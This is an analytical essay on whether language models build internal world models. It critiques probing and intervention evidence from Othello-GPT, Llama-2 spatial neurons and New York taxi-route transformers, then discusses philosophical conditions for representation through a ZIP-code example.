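To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe read the square differently, for example as black instead of white. They did this at the latest move in the game. A single edit was unlikely to be enough because later layers can still use unedited information from earlier ones, so the researchers repeated the edit from a middle layer to the last.

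If the changed board has ten legal moves, the network's ten most probable moves should be those ten. The error is the number of illegal moves in the network's top ten plus the number of legal moves missing from it, so each wrong move counts twice. Over 1,000 test positions, the average error was 0.12, or about one wrong move every 17 positions. Without the edit, the network's predictions had an average error of 2.68 against the same changed boards.

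In another 1,000 tests, on boards that no legal game can reach, the error was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the network can't have memorised which moves follow a position that never appeared in its training data.

Li and colleagues compared their edits only with making no edit, not with random edits of equal size. The missing comparison matters less here than it would if they had measured only a drop in accuracy, because each edit has to produce a particular list of legal moves, and a random edit would hardly ever do so.

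### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong labels, black and white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whether it belonged to the player about to move. A linear probe trained on these labels was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for one trained on black and white.

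Let *m* be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is black if *mt* = 1 and white if *mt* = −1. When all four combinations of *m* and *t* are equally common, no weighted sum of the two correlates with their product. A linear probe can therefore read *m* and *t* perfectly and still fail to read colour, whereas a nonlinear probe can multiply them to get it.

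(Their baseline from an untrained network is too weak, though. It scored at most 37%, well below the 61.8% from a rule that always picks each square's most common state at that point in the game. A well-fitted probe should do at least as well as always guessing "empty".)

Because the code is linear, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a single vector at each layer. This worked as well as the step-by-step method. The average error fell from 2.72 with no edit to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

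They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had just flipped. Subtracting this direction for one flipped disc should undo the flip. The average error on the resulting board was 0.49, compared with 1.69 without the edit. The edit works, but less precisely than changing the disc's owner.

Editing too few layers hardly changed the predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use information left over from earlier layers, or may correct its calculation after an edit. A weak effect from editing a single layer is therefore poor evidence that a model does not use a representation.

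Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, used a linear probe in much the same way to change the board represented at each layer. They also found that some attention heads (the components that pass information between moves) follow only one player's moves, even in a transformer with one layer.

### One board, many small rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account of Othello-GPT, in which the network updates its board and then computes the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues found that this order often does not hold late in the game. For each position, they recorded the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the network's move predictions were all correct. From about move 30, the move predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier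 layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on.

A shortcut could explain this. Near the end of the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may not need every disc's colour. Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with looser standards, requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal, and found the same pattern. But editing the network's board representation after move 30 still worked, with an average error of 0.11 compared with 1.99 for no edit. The network therefore seems to use the board together with something simpler. An intervention can show that a representation affects the output, but it can't rule out that the output also depends on something else.

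Some researchers who have analyzed the network's internals think that it updates its representation of the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares, instead of one general procedure. For example, one rule might be that if the last move was A4, the opponent held B4 and the player held C4, then B4 has changed hands. The researchers can't exclude a more general procedure that works alongside these rules.

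This is consistent with the editing results, because a board assembled from hundreds of local rules can still determine which moves the network predicts. But it changes what we should expect in unfamiliar positions. A general procedure would handle them all, while a collection of rules might fail wherever the network learned no suitable rule from the training games.

Othello-GPT has only 25 million weights and dates from 2022. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven larger or newer kinds of language model on the game, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models reached up to 99% accuracy in a test that matches their internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were similar across models. Yuan and Søgaard call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work provided. It does strengthen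 the evidence that many architectures encode the board, but matching features is a form of decoding and doesn't test whether the models use those features.

### Space neurons in Llama-2

It is harder to test whether a model uses a map of the world than whether it uses a game board, because no rule determines exactly which words should follow when a city's position on the map is changed. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons in Llama-2 whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's coefficients. Some of these neurons predicted location fairly well by themselves, although no one had trained them on coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses spatial and temporal features.

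To test this, they ran Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia articles about places, songs, films and books, with one neuron at a time set to zero. For each of two space neurons, they listed the ten passages where the model's next-token prediction error rose most.

For one neuron, all ten passages describe climate. Seven of them end just before a code such as "Aw", which stands for tropical savanna in the Köppen climate system. The largest increase in error was 2.1, which means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its former value. For the other neuron, five of the ten missing words were "Europe", as in "one of the oldest cities in Europe", and two more were "Western" and "Southern".

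These passages suggest that the neurons matter for geography, but there was no comparison with other neurons. Switching off any neuron must hurt the model more on some passages than on others, and the ten most affected passages in a large collection may share a theme by chance or because the neuron responds to that theme. The passages also fit simpler explanations. A neuron that responds to climate words would correlate with latitude, and one that responds to European topics would correlate with longitude, without either having to represent a position on a map.

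The results for two time neurons are even less clear. Most of the worst passages came just before the title of a song or album, and only two of the twenty missing tokens were part of a year. Both neurons may respond to writing about popular music, most of which is recent.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran a better-controlled test on one of these time neurons. They gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19" for a famous song, film and book, held the neuron at a series of fixed values, and tracked the next-token probabilities. They did the same with nine other neurons from that layer. Adjusting the time neuron alone could change the predicted decade for all three works.

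The comparison with nine other neurons makes this stronger evidence than the ablations, although a neuron chosen for pointing along the probe's direction may simply have a larger effect on the output than nine arbitrary ones. A fairer control would use neurons that affect the output as much but correlate with something else. The test covers only three works and no places. It gives some evidence that Llama-2-7B uses a feature related to time, but no evidence that it uses a map.

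### Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues' *More than Correlation* (2023) edited the spatial representation in two older and smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. They trained probes to predict a city's coordinates, then used the probes to adjust the models' activations, as Li and colleagues had done with the Othello board.

In their first experiment, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. When they moved the activations in an earlier layer towards the city's true coordinates, the classifier became more accurate. Moving them in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and random noise made no difference.

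The noise is a useful control, but it doesn't fix two other problems with the design. The classifier is another probe, so its answers aren't the model's own output. The edits also depend on each city's true coordinates, so they give the classifier information about the true location. If the direction is related to the country in any way, that information should help the classifier name the country, whether or not the model uses the direction.

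A more revealing test gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its final answer. This pattern is consistent with a map, but also with a set of country features, since a probe trained on coordinates would give similar coefficients to neighbouring countries.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment tested GPT-Neo's own predictions. They prompted the model with a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", edited the activation of the city's last token at layer 12, and checked the next word it predicted. Moving the activation 80 steps towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it 80 steps away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

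They suggest that extra information about location could hardly help the model because it was already close to its best, while removing the information was very harmful. But the two edits probably differed greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the target reduces the current error by a fixed percentage, and each step away increases it by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 5%, 80 steps towards the target remove 98% of the original error, so the estimate moves by about the size of that error. Eighty steps away multiply the error by 50, so the estimate moves about 49 times as far. An edit that large might ruin the prediction regardless of what the direction represents.

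A random edit of the same length would have tested this, but Chen and colleagues report the noise control only for the classifier. They left the edits' effect on tasks unrelated to geography for future work. They repeated the edits towards the truth 100 times with different random seeds and found that the tiny improvement was statistically reliable. This shows that the improvement isn't random variation, but GPT-Neo could still be using some other feature that correlates with coordinates.

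### Where is the mug?

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tests a much smaller space. It uses sentences such as "The mug is above the table", which combine everyday objects with six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. The main model was Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model from 2024. Linear probes identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 at all three reported layers.

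The obvious baseline for this result is a rule that looks for the word "above", which would also be right every time because each sentence contains its own answer. The more interesting claim, that the directions for the six relations form three axes with opposites pointing in opposite directions, mostly doesn't hold in the original activations. At layer 24, "above" and "below" are 63 degrees away from being exact opposites, and "in front" and "behind" are 84 degrees away, which makes them nearly perpendicular. These angles shrink to 12 and 6 degrees only after the researchers reduce the directions to their three strongest components.

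Tehenan and colleagues then added each direction to the activation of the last token and asked the model where the object was. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the word for the new relation.

| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The paper doesn't report a control with random directions, though adding a random direction probably wouldn't make the model write "above" 100 times out of 100. The more serious problem is that the "above" direction might have nothing to do with position and only make the model more likely to write that word.

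Asking the model where the table is relative to the mug would distinguish these explanations. The model should output "below" if the edit puts the mug above the table in the model's map, but "above" again if the edit only makes that word more likely.

The failure for "behind" is also evidence against a single front-to-back axis, since pushing along one axis should work about equally well in either direction. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

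### Routes through New York

Another way to test a model's map is to look for contradictions in its behaviour, without examining its activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes through New York, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models almost always predicted a legal next turn, and they could produce routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training.

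Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, though. A city with 100 north-south streets and 100 east-west streets would have 10,000 intersections, and a driver could go in all four directions from every one except those at the edge. A rule that allows every turn would be right 99% of the time without using the driver's location.

Vafa and colleagues therefore based their measures on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the theory of computation. It concerns systems that are always in one of a limited number of states, such as the intersection where a taxi is. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both, which gives two tests.

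On a regular grid, "north, then east" and "east, then north" lead to the same intersection. If two routes reach the same intersection and are headed for the same destination, a model with a coherent map must allow exactly the same continuations for both. Compression precision is the share of such pairs for which the model does so.

**Distinction.** Two routes that lead to different places should differ in at least one possible continuation. Distinction precision is the share of differences the model finds that are real, and distinction recall is the share of real differences that the model finds.

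The rule that allows every turn passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all routes alike, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that memorised every route separately could do well on distinction and still fail compression. Only a model that groups routes by where they lead can pass both tests.

One of the transformers learned from random walks through the city instead of efficient routes. Its compression precision was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared longer continuations as well. Therefore, for half of the pairs of routes to the same place, the model accepted some series of turns after one route but rejected it after the other.

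The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist. The models also failed to reach their destinations when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. A driver who has only memorised typical series of turns may not know where they are after a wrong turn, whereas a map would let them recover.

A detour changes the model's input instead of its activations. It needs no probe, so a badly chosen direction can't spoil the result. But it doesn't show where a failure occurs, because a model could have an accurate internal map and still plan routes badly.

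Vafa and colleagues also applied their measures to the two trained versions of Othello-GPT. The network trained on random games recovered the true structure of the game and played almost perfectly after its own move was replaced with another legal one. The network trained on championship games failed immediately after such a replacement.

The probe had found a board in that network too, so this failure shows that beating the untrained baseline doesn't guarantee a board accurate enough to play on. The probe's error was 9.4%, far below the untrained network's 25.4%, so the network had clearly learned something about the colours. But 9.4% means about six wrong squares per board, compared with about one for the network trained on random games.

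The training data probably explains much of the difference. Championship players rarely make pointless moves, so the network had few examples of the positions that follow such moves, and it was trained on far fewer games overall. A language model that learned geography from text might have the same weakness. It could answer common questions about Paris well but give inconsistent answers when a question combines places in an unusual way.

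### Asking a model for its map

A researcher can also ask a language model directly about points on the globe. The procedure is to lay a grid over the Earth, give the model the latitude and longitude of each point in a separate prompt, and ask whether the point is on land or water. If *a* and *b* are the logarithms of the probabilities of "Land" and "Water", the point gets the value

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

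and the values together form an image. Since each prompt is separate, the model can't copy a coastline from its earlier answers.

When mapped this way, the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 500 million weights, shows land everywhere. The map from the 7-billion-weight model has smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and larger models add detail. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, produces a very accurate map.

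These images need baselines as much as probes do. Water covers about 71% of the Earth, so always answering "water" would be right for that share of points spread evenly over the surface. A more demanding baseline uses a list of towns and their coordinates, and counts a point as land if a town lies within, say, 300 km. Wikipedia contains many such coordinates, and the rule would also produce smooth continents without any coastline data.

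The smooth blobs are evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a model recalls separate points, because that would produce specks of land around well-known cities instead of whole continents. But a model can also do badly for reasons unrelated to what it knows about geography. A Qwen model with extra training on computer code produced a much worse map than the ordinary version. Similarly, a person who can sketch Africa from memory may not know whether 15 degrees north and 13 degrees east is on land.

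A prompted map, unlike a probe, shows directly that a model can use geographic information in its answers. It doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it processes the name "Nairobi", because the prompt contains coordinates and no place names, while Gurnee and Tegmark's probe starts from names and has to supply the coordinates.

Comparing errors in the map implied by the model's answers with errors in the map read by the probe would help show whether the two are linked. If the model's answers put the coast of Chile too far west, and the probe puts Chilean towns too far west by a similar amount, both maps may come from one source. The comparison would have to allow for errors that any probe tends to make, such as pulling distant places towards the average. Editing the model's representation would test the link more directly. If moving the representation of "Nairobi" along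 the latitude direction changed the model's answer about the city's coordinates in proportion to the edit, it would be hard to explain the result with country features alone.

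## When does a system represent space, rather than merely carry information about it?

A simple probe for longitude can succeed on postal codes. The first digit of American ZIP codes rises from 0 in the Northeast to 9 on the Pacific coast. The table lists one city for each first digit, with its longitude in whole degrees west.

| City | ZIP code | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 02108 | 71 |
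| New York | 10001 | 74 |
| Washington | 20001 | 77 |
| Atlanta | 30303 | 84 |
| Detroit | 48201 | 83 |
| Minneapolis | 55401 | 93 |
| Chicago | 60601 | 88 |
| Dallas | 75201 | 97 |
| Denver | 80202 | 105 |
| Los Angeles | 90012 | 118 |

The best-fitting straight line, longitude = 68.2 + 4.6 × first digit, has an R² of 0.91. That score overstates how well the codes predict longitude, because the ten cities were hand-picked and the line was fitted to the same ten. The digit is almost useless for predicting latitude, since it explains about 14% of the variance and an unrelated number would explain 11% on average.

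Few people would say that ZIP codes represent longitude. Philosophers of cognitive science have proposed several conditions for representation that help explain why, and some of these philosophers now apply the same conditions to language models.

### Information and correspondence

The weakest condition is that an internal state carries information about the thing it represents. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information for this:

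I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how uncertain its value is, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose half the towns on a list are in the western half of the country, so the uncertainty about which half a town is in is 1 bit. If checking whether the first digit is 5 or more identifies the correct half for 90% of towns on each side, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the check provides 0.53 bits of information.

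Almost everything meets the condition of carrying information. ZIP codes carry information about location, and Yetman points out that a printed map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites probing results as evidence that language models meet the condition. They do, but so do averaged word vectors and untrained networks.

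A map also has a structure that matches the structure of the place. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes a definition of this from Shea (2018). Internal states v correspond structurally to things in the world if some function f assigns each state to a thing, and for every pair of states

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

where V is a relation between states and H is a relation between things. For ZIP codes, V could be "has a larger first digit than" and H "is further west than". The two relations agree for 43 of the 45 pairs of cities in the table. They disagree for Atlanta and Detroit, and for Minneapolis and Chicago.

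Under the strict definition, two exceptions are enough to break the correspondence. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) treats similarity as a matter of degree, which suits real maps better because they all simplify and distort. By that standard, the codes match longitude well.

### Newman's objection

The definition has a weakness that the mathematician Max Newman identified in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can learn only about the structure of the external world from science. Newman replied that any large enough collection of things can have any structure, because we can always define relations that produce it.

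Suppose we give Boston the digit 7, Denver 2 and Los Angeles 5. The order of the digits no longer matches longitude, so we define a new relation, R, that holds from 5 to 2, from 5 to 7, from 2 to 7, and for no other pair. Now one digit has relation R to another exactly when its city is further west. We could define such a relation for any assignment of different digits. *Is Structure Not Enough* spells out the consequence for Russell: if we claim only that some relation with the right structure exists, the only thing left to discover by observation is how many things there are.

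A probe with more coefficients than training places has the same freedom, which is why it can fit a map of an imaginary planet. Fixing the relation before looking at new cases removes much of the problem. "Has a larger first digit than" gives a prediction about an eleventh city that could turn out to be false, but R gives none because we defined it by listing pairs.

Held-out tests therefore show that a correspondence isn't just a product of how we chose the relation, but not that it is a representation. For example, a tree's rings correspond to the years of its life under a relation that anyone could fix in advance, but the tree doesn't use them to keep track of time.

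### What the postal system uses

The usual reply to Newman is that a correspondence counts as representation only if a system exploits it, meaning that the system succeeds at some task because the correspondence holds. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski turn this into the causal claim that changing how closely the internal structure matches the world should change the system's success.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine a rat in a maze it has already learned. Its place cells tend to fire together in a pattern that mirrors the distances between locations. Distorting that pattern should make the rat worse at finding food, and a larger distortion should do more harm. Changing the maze to fit the distorted pattern should restore the rat's success, although its behaviour would still be different. They conclude that success depends on the match between the pattern and the maze, not on the pattern alone.

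A thermostat fails this test. Its metal strip bends as the room warms, so similar shapes go with similar temperatures. But the thermostat would work just as well if the strip's shape at 33 °C were closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C, as long as each shape still switched the furnace correctly. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski call such a device a detector.

Suppose the postal service shuffled the first digits of ZIP codes among regions, so that New England's codes began with 6 and California's with 2, and then updated every address and sorting table. Letters would arrive as they do now. The postal system therefore doesn't use the east–west order of the digits, even though that order predicts longitude.

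The postal system does rely on ZIP codes with the same first three digits belonging to the same region. An office in Boston can send every letter whose code begins with 591 towards Billings, Montana, without reading the last two digits. If the postal service assigned five-digit codes at random, no table of three-digit prefixes could direct the mail correctly. So within the postal system, ZIP codes represent which region an address is in, but not where that region lies.

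A critic could reply that sorting by all five digits would still work, so the shared prefixes only save effort. Artiga makes a similar argument about the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. If this layout only shortens the wiring, he argues, the brain isn't using it as a map. Whether the shared prefixes represent space therefore depends on whether the postal system's task includes sorting mail quickly and cheaply.

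Even if they count as representations, the system uses them in a very simple way. Artiga describes what Gallistel calls "nominal" representation, the poorest kind of numerical representation, in which the only operation is to check whether two numbers are the same. The numbers on football shirts are an example. Two fouls by number 10 are fouls by the same player, but wearing 10 doesn't make a player twice as good as one wearing 5. Sorting by prefix likewise only requires checking whether two prefixes are the same.

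Suppose a parcel company charges a dollar for each step between the first digits of two ZIP codes. New York to Detroit costs $3, and New York to Los Angeles costs $8. These prices roughly follow the east–west distance, and shuffling the digits would break that match. The same codes therefore represent longitude for the parcel company but not for the postal service. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes more generally that a representation's function depends on the systems that use it as well as on what caused it.

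Shea adds that the relation between the states must itself affect later processing or behaviour. The parcel company meets this condition because it subtracts one digit from another. A language model that retrieved a separately stored distance for every pair of cities would not meet it, even if its activations for those cities formed a perfect map.

A probe converts a model's internal states to coordinates, but it is the researcher's tool, not part of the model. The model itself counts as using a map only if its later layers do something comparable. Intervention experiments provide convincing evidence of this for the board in Othello-GPT, but only weak evidence for geography in language models.

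### Can the map be wrong?

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information for a task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The model may be representing "waltzes" as a verb, an explanation that makes sense only if a representation can be wrong.

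ZIP codes show the difference between an error in a representation and an error in a probe. Billings has the code 59101, so the straight line puts it at 91 degrees west, about 17 degrees too far east. The error is in the line, not the code, because the postal service doesn't use the 5 to indicate longitude. But if someone swaps the first two digits on a letter to Billings and writes 95101, the letter goes to San Jose, California. That code misrepresents the region, because it leads the postal system to handle the letter as if it were going somewhere else.

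The same distinction applies when a probe puts a Canadian town in the Atlantic, because the model may not have made a mistake. The activation misrepresents the town's location only if it leads the rest of the model to process the town as if it were in the wrong place.

For a system to represent a feature, Yetman requires that it can exploit the information it carries about the feature, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the internal state carrying the information plays a causal role in that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. He leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions, arguing that someone can use an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed and get lost every time, while a driver who stays on the highways can succeed with a map that gets everything else wrong.

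These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together. None of them includes a map that could never be wrong, so they count more against explaining behaviour by accuracy alone than against Harding's criterion. Yetman offers his four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. Harding calls the three criteria building blocks for a theory.

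### Shortcuts

A map should also support inferences that its user has never made. The psychologist Edward Tolman made this a central test in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). He described rats that had learned a roundabout path to food. When the experimenters blocked that path and opened a fan of new ones, many rats chose a path that led close to the food, a shortcut that a memorised series of turns wouldn't provide.

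However, a lamp near the food may have guided the rats, so judging whether shortcuts are evidence of a map also requires a baseline. Artiga describes one candidate, template matching, in which an animal stores a snapshot of the view from a food site and later moves to reduce the difference between the snapshot and what it sees. Insects, fish, chickens and rodents do this. Template matching can lead an animal to the food by a new route without a map of how places relate to one another.

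Planning is harder to explain as a reaction to the surroundings. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski compare a person who turns left on seeing a church with one who follows satellite navigation. The first reacts to the surroundings, while the second also depends on a model of places not yet in view. A rat's place cells can fire in sequence while the rat is asleep or planning a route, which may be how it compares routes before taking one.

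ZIP codes support a few new inferences. If the postal service created the code 59199, an office that had never handled it would still send a letter with that code towards Billings. Someone who knew only the first digits of each city's codes could also guess that Denver is west of Atlanta. But the first digits give almost no information about north and south, so that person couldn't use them to work out the direction of a shortcut.

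Yetman discusses a comparable test of language models by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a model 60 examples that matched numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. They then changed every pairing but preserved the relations between the colours, as if rotating the whole colour space. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when the pairings were random.

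The rotated pairings were unlikely to appear in the training text, so the model must have used some information about how the colours relate rather than remembering each pairing. A useful baseline would be a regression from static vectors for the colour names, fitted to the same 60 examples, since those vectors may already have roughly the right arrangement.

### Two readings of a matched baseline

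Probes predict coordinates from entity vectors and from Pythia-2.8B with the same R². We could equally conclude that Pythia's map is only word association or that the vectors represent space too. Barenholtz accepts that a probing result by itself is consistent with either a representation of the world or a set of word associations.

The case for "only word association" is that this simpler explanation is enough. If static vectors produce the same score as a language model, the score is no evidence that the model represents the places that words describe. Barenholtz adds that a map should order places within a country and locate distant countries relative to each other. With an ordinary probe, the language models' advantage over static vectors is smallest on tests of this kind.

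Word vectors arguably represent space, because no condition so far requires a system to be complicated. A paper map, for example, does no processing. Suppose a program answers questions such as "Is Lisbon or Warsaw closer to Madrid?" by comparing the similarities of the cities' vectors. It would be right more often than chance because similarity falls with distance, and scrambling the vectors would make its answers worse. The program would therefore represent space, though crudely, by the standard applied to the parcel company.

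A broad definition of representation is easy to satisfy, but calling something a world model is supposed to be a stronger claim. Artiga describes the same difficulty for structural representation in general. A broad definition admits very simple mechanisms, including detectors, while a strict one adds requirements such as responding to relations or performing several mathematical operations. Those requirements may then provide the explanation that the map was supposed to provide.

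Representation depends on the system around the vectors, though both readings treat it as a property of the vectors themselves. Nothing uses GloVe vectors while they sit in an unopened file, but the program for comparing distances does use them, and its success depends on their geometry. Two systems can therefore have equal probe scores even if only one uses its map.

### Does the origin of the map debunk it?

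Explaining where a structure came from can undermine its value as evidence. If a witness would have named the same suspect whoever committed the crime, the testimony is not evidence of that suspect's guilt. Similarly, if a probe can fit random coordinates, its fit to real coordinates is not evidence that the model represents space.

Word statistics are different because, in the latent-variable model of Karkada and colleagues, changing the locations would change the statistics and therefore the map. If Nairobi were in Turkey, people would write different things about it, and its vector would be different. A chart drawn from sailors' logbooks is still a chart of the coast, even if the cartographer never left home. Similarly, word statistics explain how geography gets into the vectors, but that explanation doesn't show that the vectors lack geographic content.

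It leaves open exactly what that content is. Warsaw's vector, for example, may reflect the Cold War as well as the city's position, so it could be representing location badly or political history well. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem. If a state responds both to nearness and to something that merely accompanies it, we need a reason to call one response correct and the other an error.

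Gładziejewski and Miłkowski mention bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets respond to magnetic north, which happens to lead the bacteria to the oxygen-free water where they thrive. We could say the magnets indicate north, because that is what moves them, or oxygen-free water, because they are useful for reaching it. Similarly, an embedding responds to words, but a program that uses it to compare distances works only if the embedding tracks location.

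Theories such as Ruth Millikan's define a state's content by what the state has been useful for in the past. They tend to favour the view that a language model's states represent text, because training kept whatever improved the prediction of the next token, and location mattered only when it affected the text. But much of that text contains distances, directions and journeys, which representing location could help to predict. Yetman argues that language models have representations but takes no position on whether these concern the text or the world beyond it.

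### What counts as a world model

Researchers who disagree about whether a model has a world model often apply different tests. The table lists five requirements from work on language models and applies each to ZIP codes.

| Source | What a system must show | ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | A simple probe recovers coordinates, as a basic ingredient of a world model | Longitude fairly well from the first digit, latitude hardly at all |
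| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg | A simple function recovers the state of the world from the activations, but not from the input | No, because the code is itself the input |
| Marcus | Later processing can use the map | Yes for regions, no for longitude |
| Vafa and colleagues | Behaviour is the same after different routes to one place, and differs when the places differ | Yes for regions, since letters are sorted alike wherever they were posted |
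| Barenholtz | An advantage over word associations that goes beyond sorting places into groups | No, because the postal system needs only the region |

These requirements can't be ranked from weak to strong. The postal system meets Vafa and colleagues' requirement at the level of regions, but fails Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's because someone else has already written the destination on the envelope. A network could meet the second requirement and fail the first by computing an accurate map that doesn't affect its output.

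None of the five requirements would show that a system has the dynamic causal model that Gurnee and Tegmark distinguish from their own result. A postal system with such a model could work out which deliveries from Boston to Billings would be late if a bridge closed. The closure would not change the codes on the letters.
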